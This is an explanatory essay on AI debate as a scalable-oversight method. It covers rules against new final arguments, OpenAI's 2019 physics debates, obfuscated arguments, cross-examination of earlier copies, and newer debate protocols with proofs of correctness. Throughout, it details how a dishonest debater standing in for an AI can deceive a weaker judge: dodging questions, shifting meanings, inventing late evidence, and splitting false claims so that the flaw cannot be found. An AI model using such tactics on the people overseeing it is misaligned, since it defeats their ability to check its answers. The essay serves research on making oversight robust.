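A model may also fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. To test a ban on new material, researchers could have people compare every final statement with the earlier transcript and mark each new fact or argument. They would then need to report how often debaters broke the rule, how often the judge noticed, and whether violations changed the verdict. The test would be most useful with debaters trained to win, because their training most strongly rewards finding loopholes.

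### Telling a new argument from a reply

Patent judges are experts, but they still find it hard to tell new arguments from permitted responses. Panels applied the limits on surreplies very inconsistently before the 2020 rule, according to Patents Post-Grant's *Final Rule Package Updates Current PTAB Practices with Two Additions* (2020). Some violations are obvious, as in a case Wright and Johnson describe between Satco and Seoul Semiconductor, where the board struck eight exhibits that the patent owner had first introduced in its surreply.

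The exception for cross-examination is less clear. A patent owner can show the witness a new document during questioning and then try to file it with the transcript. Jones Day's *Deposition Exhibits Allowed With Sur-Replies (Sometimes)* (2021) reports that panels have had to clarify when this is allowed.

Some versions of the rule are easier to enforce in an AI debate than others. If debaters quote from a fixed text, a program can check whether a quotation appeared in an earlier round. A language model could probably list the factual claims in a debate and flag any that first appear at the end, though it might fail to recognize a claim in different words. It is much harder to decide whether a new interpretation of an old fact is a new argument or a fair answer to the opponent's last one.

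A weak judge who tries to delete new material could do considerable damage. Suppose 100 debates each end with a disputed passage, and 50 of these passages are new material and 50 are fair replies. A judge who classifies 80% of each kind correctly will delete 40 passages of new material and 10 fair replies. A judge who classifies only 60% correctly will delete 30 and 20, and 20 of the 50 remaining passages will still be new material.

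The same mistakes do less harm if the judge responds to a suspicious passage by allowing a surreply instead of deleting it. In the second example, opponents would get 20 unnecessary chances to answer a fair reply, which would take some time, but no honest debater would lose a rebuttal. The 20 new passages the judge missed would still go unanswered. Allowing a surreply in every debate would let opponents answer those too, and the judge would then only have to watch for new evidence in the surreply.

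The penalty also matters, because Bob risks nothing by including a forbidden passage if the judge deletes only that passage. Patent judges sometimes reject the whole reply. The law firm MG-IP summarises a case about labelling DNA in which the board refused to consider any of a challenger's reply, or an expert's statement, because at least part of the reply was improper. The board said it would not try to sort the proper parts from the improper ones.

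To see how this changes Bob's incentives, suppose the legitimate part of his last statement raises his chance of winning by *v*, the new matter would raise it by a further *g*, and the judge catches new matter with probability *c*. If the judge then throws out the whole statement, Bob gains by including the new matter only when

(1 − *c*)(*v* + *g*) > *v*, which means *c* < *g* / (*v* + *g*).

If *v* is 10 percentage points and *g* is 20, the judge has to catch new matter more than two-thirds of the time to deter a debater from adding it. The harsher penalty also hurts honest debaters. If the judge wrongly rejects one fair statement in five, an honest debater loses 2 of those 10 points on average and may start leaving out good answers that look too new.

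The opponent can make the judge's task easier by pointing out new arguments. In one American form of parliamentary debate, a debater who thinks the last speaker has introduced a new argument can interrupt with a point of order, and the judge rules on it. In an AI debate, Alice could get one objection after Bob's final statement. She could mark a passage as new, but not argue about whether it is true. The judge would then only have to compare that passage with the earlier transcript, which is much easier than finding out whether 14 cables are cracked.

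If nobody had mentioned the condition of the cables before, the judge could uphold Alice's objection and remove the inspection. But if Alice had written in round three that the cables were sound, Bob could say he was answering her. The judge might then have to overrule the objection, and the invented cracks would stay in the debate.

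## OpenAI's 2019 physics debates

A right of reply or a ban on new arguments protects an honest debater only if she can make good use of her turns. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people and found that honest debaters often failed to pin down dishonest ones, even with plenty of turns. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe what went wrong and the rules they wrote in response.

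The debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their judges. One debater, here called Alice, defended the correct answer and was always honest, while the other, Bob, defended a clearly worse one. The judge had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, and the team aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

The team set the target this high because earlier trials had disappointing results. It first showed transcripts to online workers and checked whether debates improved their accuracy. It then switched to very capable judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but even they weren't reliable. The team decided that any real advantage for honesty should be obvious without statistics.

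The OpenAI team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team wanted questions that debaters could answer by understanding the physics. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what happens, but nobody on the team could explain why. We can therefore learn little from these debates about a claim like the invented bridge inspection, which nobody can refute by reasoning alone.

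### Replies that don't answer

In the early debates, Alice and Bob took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. In one, Alice asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. Bob didn't want to answer, so he asked what she meant by "varying" and added a question of his own. Judges found it hard to track which objections a debater had answered, and both sides often repeated their most persuasive point in new words. With another turn, Alice could have repeated her question, but Bob could have avoided it again.

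Bob could also mislead the judge without saying anything false, by breaking the problem down in an unhelpful way and then making true statements that pointed to the wrong answer. Alice seemed to do worse when she spent the debate attacking his explanation than when she gave her own and he had to attack it. The team also worried about first- and last-mover advantages but did not measure them. It decided that the debaters should move simultaneously, and that each should have to build an argument and be able to attack the other's.

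### The 2019 rules

A debate under the new rules went as follows.

1. Alice and Bob simultaneously write arguments for their positions. Each argument consists of two to four claims and has a limit of 250 characters, including the position it supports.
2. They simultaneously write objections to each other's arguments, again with 250 characters each. An objection can concern a single claim or the way the claims fit together.
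3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, in which one debater defends the original claim and the other defends the objection. Whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.
5. The debate ends when it reaches a fixed depth limit or when no challenged objection is left. The judge then decides only the claim in the final round, reading earlier rounds for context.

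Bob now has to accept an awkward objection or risk the entire debate on it, so he can no longer ignore it. The team hadn't decided who should choose the objection in step 4, so to be cautious it let the dishonest debater choose.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes described this kind of debate as following one path down a tree of claims until it reaches something a person can check. The team's illustration resembles the prime-counting debate in the 2018 proposal. Bob claims there are 9 primes up to 20, and Alice objects that there are 8. To defend his total, Bob has to break it into parts, such as 5 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. The second count is right, so Alice objects to the first and says there are 4 primes up to 10.

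Bob challenges this, and it becomes the subject of the next round. He might say that there are 3 primes up to 5 and 2 between 5 and 10. Alice objects that there is only one between 5 and 10. The judge only has to check that 7 is the only prime from 6 to 10, instead of counting all the primes up to 20.

Under the same rules, the bridge debate would narrow from "the bridge is unsafe" to "an inspection found cracks in 14 cables" and stop there. The judge would know which fact mattered but wouldn't have the inspection records to check it.

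### What the judge infers from silence

If a debate ends before the depth limit because no challenged objection is left, the team tells the judge to assume that any objection a debater conceded was probably valid and that nobody had an obvious objection to anything else. The judge should also assume that at least one debater is completely honest, so anything both debaters accept counts as true.

These assumptions are reasonable while rounds remain, because Alice could have objected to any error she saw in Bob's argument and won the next round if he denied it.

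That reasoning fails at the depth limit. Alice and Bob still write objections, but there is no further round in which to concede or challenge them. If Bob's last objection mentions cracked cables for the first time, the judge can't infer anything from Alice's silence about it. The rules therefore drop the assumptions about objections at the depth limit, and the judge has to decide based on how strong the debaters' written arguments are.

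In the online discussion *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020), Christiano stated the rule more generally. With no rounds left, the judge makes a best guess. With *N* + 1 rounds left and no challenge, the judge assumes that the debaters could have defended every statement in a debate of *N* rounds. So if a claim goes unchallenged with one round left, the judge assumes only that a debater could have defended it to a judge making a best guess. The hope is that the lack of a challenge supports a claim more strongly when more rounds remain. Christiano called how much the judge can infer from the lack of a challenge "basically the open research question".

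Abram Demski, who had started the discussion, thought it was a mistake to tell the debaters how many rounds were left, because they could then make indefensible statements at the very end. One step earlier, they could make statements that nobody could refute in a single step, and so on back through the debate. Demski preferred to end the debate at a random point.

Christiano did not think the objection was very important. If a debater at the depth limit says that X is true because of Y and Z, the judge should accept this only if Y, Z and the inference are all self-evident. Otherwise "I suspect X" is a better answer than "definitely X", and a debater gains little from a bold last claim. This advice is sensible but requires a sceptical judge, and fabricated quotations easily swayed the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment.

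The inference can fail in earlier rounds too, because debaters choose what to concede based on their chances of winning. Suppose Alice expects to win 85% of the time if she concedes an objection. If she challenges it, the whole debate will depend on it, and she thinks she would win that round 80% of the time. She should concede, even though the objection is probably wrong, and the judge would then assume it was probably right. Barnes and colleagues knew that this made their instruction inaccurate, but they found it hard to correct because what the judge should infer depends on how debaters decide, which depends on what the judge will infer.

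Demski later tried to make concessions more honest by changing the scoring. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a debater gets 1 point for a convincing refutation and loses 2 if the opponent then refutes it. Suppose Bob has no honest reply left, and the debate will end before Alice can answer with probability *p*. If she is sure to refute a false reply whenever she gets the chance, he can expect

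1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

points from it, so he should concede unless *p* is above one half. If he lost only 1 point, he could expect to gain *p*, and a false reply would always be worth trying.

However, Rohin Shah pointed out that the larger penalty can also make an honest debater concede. Bob could open with a false claim, and Alice might concede because she fears losing 2 points if Bob answers her refutation dishonestly. Demski agreed this was a serious problem. In the same exchange, Shah argued that no scoring rule can single out honesty if every argument, including every true one, has a convincing rebuttal. Whoever speaks last may then win. Honest debaters can count on winning only if dishonest ones run out of convincing replies before the debate ends.

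### Cross-examining an earlier copy

Under the team's new rules, Bob found another way to evade Alice's attacks. Debaters could not define their terms precisely in only 250 characters, so Bob could wait to see which part of his argument Alice attacked and then decide what he had meant.

In a debate about an iceberg containing a large air bubble, the dishonest debater, Bob, argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. When his opponent, Alice, attacks the claim that displacement increases, Bob can say he meant only the ice, and when she attacks the claim that this makes the water spill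 over, he can say he meant both.

Alice can point out that he has changed his meaning, but explaining this takes up much of her limited space, and the judges did not reliably follow the explanation. She may therefore lose even though she has a turn to respond and knows what is wrong.

To fix this, the team let each debater cross-examine an earlier copy of the other. For an AI system, this means saving a copy of Bob when he writes a claim, so that Alice can later ask it whether "the iceberg" included the air. The copy doesn't know which step she will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. The question and the answer are each limited to 200 characters. Alice can ask several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer she likes in place of an argument. The judge reads only what she shows, so the questioning takes little of the judge's time.

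If the copy consistently says it meant only the ice, Alice attacks the step from the ice to the spilled water. If it consistently says it meant the ice and the air, she attacks the claim that displacement increases. If its answers vary, she shows the judge the contradiction. Bob could still refuse to give a clear answer, but the team hoped Alice could then quote the refusal whenever he tried to rely on the claim.

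The prime-number debate has a similar ambiguity, because "between 5 and 10" might or might not include 5. In the team's example, Bob's copy says it doesn't, which makes his count of 2 wrong. If the copy had included 5, the count would have been right, since 5 and 7 are both prime. But Bob would then have counted 5 twice, because he had already counted it among the primes up to 5. Alice could have objected that his two counts don't add up to the number of primes up to 10.

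Cross-examination works somewhat like precommitment in the pixel game, except that Bob commits to the details of his argument as well as to an answer. It can't clear up a claim that first appears in his last objections, because Alice has no turn left to question him, but it could help her prepare for one. In the bridge debate, she could ask a copy of Bob from the first round whether any inspection had found cracked cables. If the copy said no, she could show the judge that answer before Bob's last statement, and an invented inspection would then contradict it. If the copy said yes, the claim would come out while she could still produce her records. But she would have to think of the question, and asking it would use up space she might need for something else.

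In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle much harder problems. With perfect debaters, it extends the method from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long but easy to check step by step. Barnes and colleagues also thought it helped in their debates, but gave no accuracy figures.

The researchers couldn't copy human debaters, so they had to approximate doing so. If a debater's answer surprised the opponent, the two could go back to the ambiguous statement and replay the debate from there. This required good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back forever. Another idea was to use teams of two, in which a partner who had seen only the earlier part of the debate would also answer the question. Both methods gave debaters a reason to make their meaning clear in advance.

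### Obfuscated arguments

By August 2020, the team was confident enough in its debate rules to invite people to look for weaknesses in them. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for people who were good at physics and deception to argue against trained honest debaters. Judges would have five minutes for the final round. Barnes expected the honest side to win if it understood the answer and had practised.

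Four months later, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), reported a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong even though neither can find the flaw.

Barnes had already run into this while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the water had to go equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Arguing the dishonest side, Barnes used Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to claim that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake.

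Logic gives a simple recipe for such arguments. Suppose Bob wants to defend a false claim *F*. He picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and then asserts two things:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

One of these must be false, because together they would prove *F*. But Alice doesn't know whether *A* is true, so she doesn't know which one to attack. (If *A* is false, the second statement counts as true in formal logic, because it only applies when *A* is true.) Bob can defend each statement the same way, which gives him four statements, then eight, with exactly one of them false.

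After ten such steps, Bob has 1,024 statements. A debate follows only one path through them, so if Alice has to guess at every step, she has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one. If she reaches any other statement, the judge finds it true and decides for Bob. With three steps, her chance would be one in eight. Adding rounds can therefore lower her chances, because each one lets Bob split his argument again.

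Her silence also becomes very weak evidence for the argument. If she examines one of the 1,024 statements at random and finds no fault, a judge who started at even odds should be only about 50.02% confident in the argument. Under the 2019 rules, a judge who saw no objection would assume the argument had no obvious flaw. That assumption is correct here, but the judge might well accept the conclusion too.

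The prime-number debate avoids this only because Alice can count the primes in each half. In a much larger range, both debaters might have to estimate. If Bob's total is slightly too high, he can spread the excess evenly over both halves. Alice can't tell which half contains an error, so she has to choose one at random. Each choice removes about half of the remaining excess, so by the time the range is small enough to count exactly, Bob's figure for it is probably correct. Barnes and colleagues had described this problem in their first report.

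### Why the judge can't just distrust long arguments

A judge who never trusted an argument too large to check would also reject some honest arguments, which can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest explanations to compare with the obfuscated ones, and each contained around 30 claims when it was less than half complete. To favour the honest side at the end of a path, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable. A judge who was 99% sure of each of 60 independent claims would be only about 55% sure that all of them were true.

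Bob can say that Alice's long argument probably has a mistake somewhere, although he can't find it, which is exactly what she says about his. Every step the judge checks in her argument will be right, and so will almost every step in his.

Sometimes the judge has other clues. Barnes and Christiano give the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Alice can use a standard test to prove that it has factors without finding them. Bob claims that it has none below some number *X* and none above it. One of his two claims must be false, but Alice would have to factor the number to say which. She could probably explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than showing that they exist, so her failure to find them means little. In the physics debates, an expert might suspect an argument because they have solved many similar problems, and that suspicion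 is difficult to justify to a layperson step by step.

Debate would be unnecessary if both sides could write out their complete arguments and the judge or a trained model could check every step for errors. This is often impossible. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), an AI system's own computation may be short while the version a person could follow is too long for the system to write out.

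Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters can rely on finding flaws only if an argument is fairly small or would need many errors to reach a false conclusion. If a false conclusion required 100 of Bob's 1,024 statements to be false, checking two dozen at random would find at least one false statement about nine times in ten. They doubted that arguments for many important decisions would be this small or robust.

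It is less certain how often real debaters would use obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct one for every physics question they had been studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In free-form debates, a dishonest debater may not need such an elaborate argument, since dodging and ambiguity already work.

Where such an argument is available, though, no remedy that only gives the opponent more turns will work. Suppose that instead of inventing an inspection in round three, Bob had presented a thousand-step calculation in round one purporting to show that the bridge will collapse. Alice could answer in every round, cross-examine him and speak last, but if she couldn't find the faulty step, she could only tell the judge that there must be one. Under the 2019 rules, Bob could still win. Later researchers have looked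 for protocols that reward honesty even when nobody can find the flaw.

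## Debate protocols with proofs of correctness

If Alice can run Bob's thousand-step calculation about the bridge herself, she can find the faulty step by comparing his results with hers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) builds a debate protocol on this idea and proves that the honest debater can always win. Later protocols cover some arguments in which neither debater can find the flaw. All of these protocols end with a small question for the judge to settle, so nobody wins just by making the last claim.

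In these protocols, Alice puts forward an answer and Bob disputes it, and either of them may be the liar.

### Ten halvings

The 2023 protocol builds on the halving game that Irving and colleagues used for simulations. Alice states the midpoint of a 1,024-step computation, and Bob picks the half to dispute. After ten halvings, the judge carries out the one remaining step.

Suppose Alice is lying, and the states she gives are correct up to step 699 and wrong from step 700 onwards.

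| Halving | Steps in dispute | Alice's midpoint | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,024 | 512, correct | Second |
| 2 | 512 to 1,024 | 768, wrong | First |
| 3 | 512 to 768 | 640, correct | Second |
| 4 | 640 to 768 | 704, wrong | First |
| 5 | 640 to 704 | 672, correct | Second |
| 6 | 672 to 704 | 688, correct | Second |
| 7 | 688 to 704 | 696, correct | Second |
| 8 | 696 to 704 | 700, wrong | First |
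| 9 | 696 to 700 | 698, correct | Second |
| 10 | 698 to 700 | 699, correct | Second |

Bob has run the computation once and kept a list of the correct states. If Alice's midpoint matches his list, he disputes the second half; otherwise, he disputes the first. The disputed part therefore always starts in a correct state and ends in a wrong one. When only the step from 699 to 700 is left, the judge runs it and gets a different result from Alice's.

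An honest Alice also runs the computation once and reads the midpoints off her list. The last step is correct whichever halves Bob chooses, so she wins.

So each honest debater does about 1,024 steps of work, while the judge runs one step and checks that the ten midpoints are possible states. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because honest debaters need little more effort than the task takes, and the judge needs far less. The 2018 proof let the honest debater use unlimited computing power. In this protocol only the dishonest debater may have it, and it doesn't help because more computing can't make a false step true.

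Alice can't reply to Bob's tenth choice. This does no harm, because the choice only determines which step the judge checks, and Bob loses if that step is correct.

The steps can involve human judgement as well as arithmetic. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have in mind long tasks such as drafting a contract, where many steps depend on what a person would think of a sentence. The debaters predict these judgements, and the judge asks a real person only about the disputed step, so the amount of human work stays the same however long the contract is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) stress in the published version of the paper that the debaters may lie about their predictions, since the proof requires only that they can predict accurately.

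If each state is large, even ten midpoints are a lot to read. A second version of the debate has just two statements: Alice writes out the whole computation, and Bob names one step. The judge reads only that step and whatever it depends on.

### When people give different answers

People don't always agree, so a step that depends on human judgement may have a different outcome each time. Irving and colleagues left this case open in 2018. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras solve it by letting both debaters contribute to the randomness, so that a dishonest debater can't choose the outcomes.

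At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes. Each debater then asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the fractional part. If Alice's probability is 0.75 and the random numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the result is 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the step counts as a yes. The result is random as long as one of the debaters is honest.

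Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. One example in the paper is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study's method. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to 75%.

If Bob never objects, the verdict is the output of Alice's computation, so the protocol treats his silence as agreement. This is reasonable here because he can estimate each probability himself and can object after any step, including the last.

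This version is only practical if small errors in the human judgements don't add up to a large error in the answer. If shifting every judgement's probability by one percentage point can shift the final answer's probability by at most *K* points, the number of people the judge must ask grows with *K*². Even for *K* = 1, the paper's formula requires about 20 million human answers to the one disputed question. The constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, so fewer answers might be enough, but a handful of raters could not confirm a probability of 75%. The proof guarantees that the honest debater wins at least 60% of debates, and repeating the debate can raise that rate. A version of this proof was also checked with the proof checker Lean.

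All versions of the protocol require an argument that the debaters can write out in full. A programmer defending a large software change would have to document every part of it thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A step-by-step check that RSA-2048 has no factors in some huge range would be far too long for either debater, so obfuscated arguments remain a problem.

### Betting against probabilities

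*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives Bob an easier task than finding the false part of Alice's argument. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to find a mistake in his probabilities.

Alice begins by answering the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A round then goes as follows.

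1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the current claim would then be true.
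5. If this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference and Bob loses it. If it differs in the other direction, Bob gains and Alice loses.
6. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Alice moves last in each round, but she only chooses a subject, so Bob's probabilities are the last claims the judge receives in that round. Alice can't argue with them, but she can bet against them in the next round.

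Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the range that must contain its smaller factor into ten intervals and says that none of them contains it. Bob knows that exactly one of these subclaims is false, but not which, so he says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know which one is false either, so she picks an interval at random and bets that 90% is too low. If a human could check that interval next, she would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 one time out of ten, which averages to zero. Betting that 90% is too high would also average to zero.

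Bob's probabilities must also be consistent with each other. If he had treated the ten subclaims as independent, all of them would be true in about 35% of draws, even though he had said that RSA-2048 was certainly not prime. Alice would gain 0.35, before weighting, by betting that his first probability was too low.

### What a false estimate costs

The stakes have to rise from round to round for an honest Alice to win. Suppose she claims that most of the 99 papers on a drug support its use, and 66 of them do. Bob wants the judge to reject this claim. The debate has one split followed by a human check of one paper, and the stakes rise fourfold at each step. Alice first gets a reward of 1/16 if a draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. The bet after the split has a weight of 1/4, and the bet on the human check a weight of 1.

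The table gives Alice's average payoff if Bob is honest and if he starts with a probability of 20%. In the second case, he can either be honest about the papers or adjust his probabilities for them to match the 20%.

| Source of payoff | Bob is honest | Bob says 20%, then is honest | Bob says 20% and stays consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting payment | 0.0625 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Bet after the split | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
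| Bet on the human check | 0 | 0 | At least 0.20 |
| Total | 0.0625 | 0.2125 | At least 0.2125 |

By lying, Bob takes 0.05 from Alice's starting payment, but he loses at least 0.20 later.

The last column depends on a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. A split is *ρ*-stable if changing each subclaim's probability by at most *ε* changes the conclusion's probability by at most *ρε*. Alice's claim fails only if at least 17 of the 66 supporting papers are wrong. To make it fail in 80% of draws, Bob has to misstate the probability for at least one paper by at least 20 percentage points, and Alice picks that paper for the human check. Here *ρ* is about 4.

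If Alice's conclusion had depended on all 99 papers being right, *ρ* would be 99. Bob could then support his false 20% by lowering each paper's probability by less than one percentage point, and Alice would have almost nothing to bet against. An honest Alice who can defend the truth only with such an argument may lose. The proof requires stability only to protect her, since an honest Bob can still win on average against an unstable false argument.

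Mathematical proofs are a typical unstable case, because one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker for the proofs in an argument and debating the rest.

In the last round, Alice bets and Bob can't reply. A person then settles the bet by examining evidence from a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. This stops Alice from changing her evidence to suit Bob's latest probability, much as cross-examining an earlier copy does.

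The guarantee is weaker than the one for halving because it holds only on average over many questions. It also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds a good response to it (a Stackelberg equilibrium). To imitate this in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice.

Finding a suitable Bob may be difficult. The proof shows that one exists, but it constructs his probabilities by repeatedly correcting them against the true answers. Nobody has those answers for the questions that matter, so the proof doesn't give a practical way to train him. Its limit on his effort also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims. The exponential factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99 papers, so the result is useful only when Alice splits a claim into a few parts at a time.

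The first version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the present authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof.

### Checking a random part of the argument

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* introduced a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, in which Bob doesn't have to estimate any probabilities. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random, and they repeat the process with it. When no further split is needed, a person checks the remaining claim, and Alice loses if her answer to it was wrong.

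Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support the drug, when most do not. At least 17 of the 66 must then be false examples, so a random pick finds one at least a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single false example would overturn her majority, and Bob might have just one chance in 50 of picking it. If the rules limit *ρ* to 4, Bob can object to this split, and Alice loses even if all 50 papers do support the drug.

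Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the papers to calculate how often to pick each one. He doesn't need to know anything about the papers themselves. Obfuscation doesn't help Alice, because Bob picks at random and never tries to find the false subclaim.

If Alice's main claim is false, a debate with *d* splits exposes a lie with a probability of at least

1/*ρᵈ*.

With *ρ* = 4 and three splits, this is one in 64. It would take about 190 debates to have a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Checking everything would require checking 99³ claims, nearly a million.

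The paper also proves that no other protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking people questions. If every split in the argument has a sensitivity of at least 4, any such protocol that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 human answers. A much better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

The method doesn't help with some arguments. A 1,024-step calculation is correct only if both halves are correct, so each halving has *ρ* = 2. After ten halvings, Bob has one chance in 1,024 of catching a single false step, the same chance as a debater who has to guess under the 2019 rules.

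But where the arguments are stable, the guarantee is stronger than in the 2025 protocol. For every individual question, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the best probabilities for Bob to assign may depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways. The authors expect debaters to be easier to train when neither's best strategy depends on the other's.

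If Bob says Alice's split is too sensitive, she can't reply, but the judge doesn't have to trust him because anyone can repeat the calculation. If he picks a subclaim instead, he isn't asserting anything. The last claim in the debate is Alice's answer to the final question. A person checks that answer, and Bob gets no reply.

### Nobody has trained these debaters yet

None of the papers that introduced these protocols reports an experiment with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) leave such experiments to future work. They recommend giving the two debaters different roles and asking them for explicit probabilities, which researchers could get by sampling a model's answer many times.

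The experiment by Kenton and colleagues in 2026 is similar in some ways, but Bob writes criticisms instead of probabilities, and the judge assesses Alice's whole solution instead of one small part. In the comparison runs without Bob, the judge had instructions to reject any solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it, because Alice might cite results that don't exist. This rule, like the protocols, denies a debater credit for a claim the judge can't check. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, developers have also trained models to do mathematics by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise the criticism.

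The proofs show that good strategies exist, but training still has to find them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, part of a research agenda at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls for a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and "exploration guarantees", which are assurances that training tries enough strategies to find the winning ones.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show how training can get stuck. Earlier theory mostly assumes that the debaters know how the judge decides, but in their model the debaters have to learn this from the verdicts. In one example, Alice starts with a wrong answer and an argument that Bob could defeat, but he keeps making a reply that fails. Alice wins every time, so she has no reason to change her answer. In another example, opponents can make a mistake in half of all rounds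 even when each plays the best strategy for its position, while two cooperating debaters would make at most one mistake in total.

Bob's training matters even more once the system is in use. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras expect debates to continue at that stage without human judges, and the system accepts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. If he has not learned to find flaws, his silence is not evidence that her answer is right.

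### If the judge gets the last check wrong

When a debate ends on a small question, the result depends heavily on the answer to that question. A judge without the inspection records still couldn't settle the bridge debate. The 2023 paper lists as an open problem whether debate can still work when people answer some questions wrongly.

Even occasional random mistakes cause trouble. In the example with 190 debates, if people wrongly reject a true final claim 1% of the time, an honest Alice would get through all 190 debates only about 15% of the time. The judge could instead measure her failure rate. An honest Alice would fail in about 1% of debates and a dishonest one in at least 2.5%, but telling these rates apart reliably could take around 750 debates.

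Repetition doesn't help with a mistake that people make every time. If nearly everyone believes some false claim about fatigue in steel cables, a dishonest Alice can split her argument so that all the false parts depend on that claim. The judges will then accept whichever part Bob picks.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore treats the two kinds of error differently. Asking enough people can reduce random errors, but the debate's structure has to be safe even when people share a mistake. Designers could, for example, change when the debate consults people or how it trains them. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes a protocol with a single AI system and no opponent. One of its results covers computations that still give the correct answer when a small share of the human judgements in them are wrong, but too many shared mistakes would still break the guarantee.

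Wrong verdicts can also do lasting damage in training. In the worst cases that Lechner and colleagues constructed, the debaters' mistakes grow with the number of wrong verdicts multiplied by the difficulty of the learning problem. If the best debaters would make ten mistakes while learning from a perfect judge, five wrong verdicts could cause on the order of 50 mistakes. When a model learns from labelled examples instead, each wrong label causes only about one mistake in the long run.

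Language models acting as judges accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. Elasky and colleagues found that wrongly accepted answers made up at least 70% of the judges' errors in 14 of 20 settings. For the three best judges in *SLMJury* (2026), the share was roughly 60% to 65%. These models judged whole answers, and they might do better on one small step. But if they are also too ready to accept the final claim, a dishonest Alice benefits.

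A jury is a natural remedy. Three judges who are each right 90% of the time reach a correct majority about 97% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 90% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that language models' mistakes overlapped so much that the weaker judges outvoted the best one, which did better alone than the panel did.

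People may make more varied mistakes than language models, but they also share biases. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier research that had seemed to show benefits from a simple oversight method, and warned that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors. A human jury would help most if its members had different backgrounds and answered separately before discussing the question.

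### Side claims in a debate with the right verdict

Even a judge who makes no mistakes can come away with a false belief about something other than the question debated. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue that debaters can often reach the same correct verdict in several ways, by choosing which true points to make, how to present them and in what order. These choices may affect what else the judge believes.

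In one of their examples, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice correctly argues that it is. She also wants the judge to think that poor maintenance caused the damage, so she chooses evidence that suggests this, such as missed inspections and old paint. Even if the real cause was a design fault, each of her statements could be true, and the verdict would still be right.

Bob might know about the design fault and have several turns left, but he has no reason to mention it because the cause of the damage doesn't affect who wins. More turns or a right of reply wouldn't change this.

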